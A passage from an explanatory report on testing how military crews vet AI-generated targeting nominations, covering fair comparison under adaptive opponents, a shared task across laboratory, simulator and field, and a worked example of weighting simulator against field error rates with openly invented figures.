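### Keeping an unpredictable exercise comparable

An opponent who adapts makes the exercise more realistic but makes comparisons between crews less fair. A tired crew may face a cunning opponent, while another crew faces one whose radios have broken down. These differences average out only if there are many crews.

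The agency could prepare a pool of test nominations and distribute them at random among crews and conditions. These would allow a fair comparison of tired and rested operators, while nominations that arise from the opponent's moves would show how crews handle surprises. The agency should report error rates separately for the two kinds of nomination. If crews accept 6% of the prepared wrong nominations but 20% of the wrong ones caused by the opponent, the prepared ones were too easy.

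The software company should not update the model during the trial, because the effects of an update could be mistaken for those of fatigue. Its programmers should not sit beside the operators unless they would do so in real operations.

### One task in the laboratory, simulator and field

Field trials will always be rare, so most evidence will continue to come from laboratories and simulators. Their results are hard to compare because each experiment uses its own task. Researchers could solve this by running the same task in the laboratory, the simulator and the field, with the same software, display, choices and scoring.

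The replica of a real targeting system in *Black Box Warfare* shows that the first step is possible. An unclassified replica like this could run on a laptop at a university, in a simulator and in a tent.

The division of work must also stay the same across settings. If laboratory participants answer before they see the software's label but field crews see the label first, that difference alone could change the error rates. Operators who take part in more than one setting need new nominations each time because they would remember the old ones. Researchers could write one large pool of nominations and randomly assign them to the three settings.

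With a shared task, they can change one part of the situation at a time. The figures here are invented:

| Participants and setting | Main change from the previous row | Wrong nominations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a quiet room | | 18% |
| Operators in a quiet room | people | 8% |
| Operators in a simulator | workload and tempo | 12% |
| Operators in a field exercise | sleep loss, physical strain and a live opponent | 20% |

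The first and last rows look similar because the students' lack of skill happens to produce about as many errors as the crews' difficult conditions. This doesn't make students in a quiet room a good substitute for tired crews. With different software, the error rates could easily diverge, for example if a clearer display helped the students but not the crews.

Test specialists already have ways to combine results from different settings. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, a report for the Pentagon's operational test office, describe work on Bayesian methods that draw on manufacturers' tests, developmental tests, simulations and operational tests together. The aim is to evaluate weapons faster. In a simple version, each simulator decision counts as a fraction $a$ of a field decision:

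$$\text{combined error rate}=\frac{\text{field errors}+a\times\text{simulator errors}}{\text{field decisions}+a\times\text{simulator decisions}}$$

In an invented example, operators accept 20 of 400 wrong nominations in a simulator (5%) and 12 of 100 in the field (12%). Counting all decisions equally gives a combined rate of 6.4%, while counting each simulator decision as a tenth of a field decision gives 10%. The larger simulator sample can outweigh the field evidence, and the combined rate depends heavily on the weight someone chooses for simulator decisions. Pooling simulator and field results makes more sense for a part that breaks equally often in both settings than for an operator who behaves differently in each.

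Using the same task in the simulator and the field also lets a force measure the gap between them and use it to adjust later simulator results. In the example, the odds of accepting a wrong nomination are about 2.6 times as high in the field as in the simulator. If a software update raises the simulator rate to 8%, applying the same ratio gives a predicted field rate of about 18%. A force could then test every update in a simulator and hold a field trial perhaps once a year.

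The prediction is still very uncertain. With only 12 errors in the field and 20 in the simulator, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.5, which puts the predicted field rate between about 10% and 32%. Correcting for repeated decisions by the same operators would widen this range. An update may also change the ratio, for instance if the new version shows more information that rested operators use and tired ones ignore. The agency should therefore write down the simulator's prediction before each new field trial and compare it with what the crews do.
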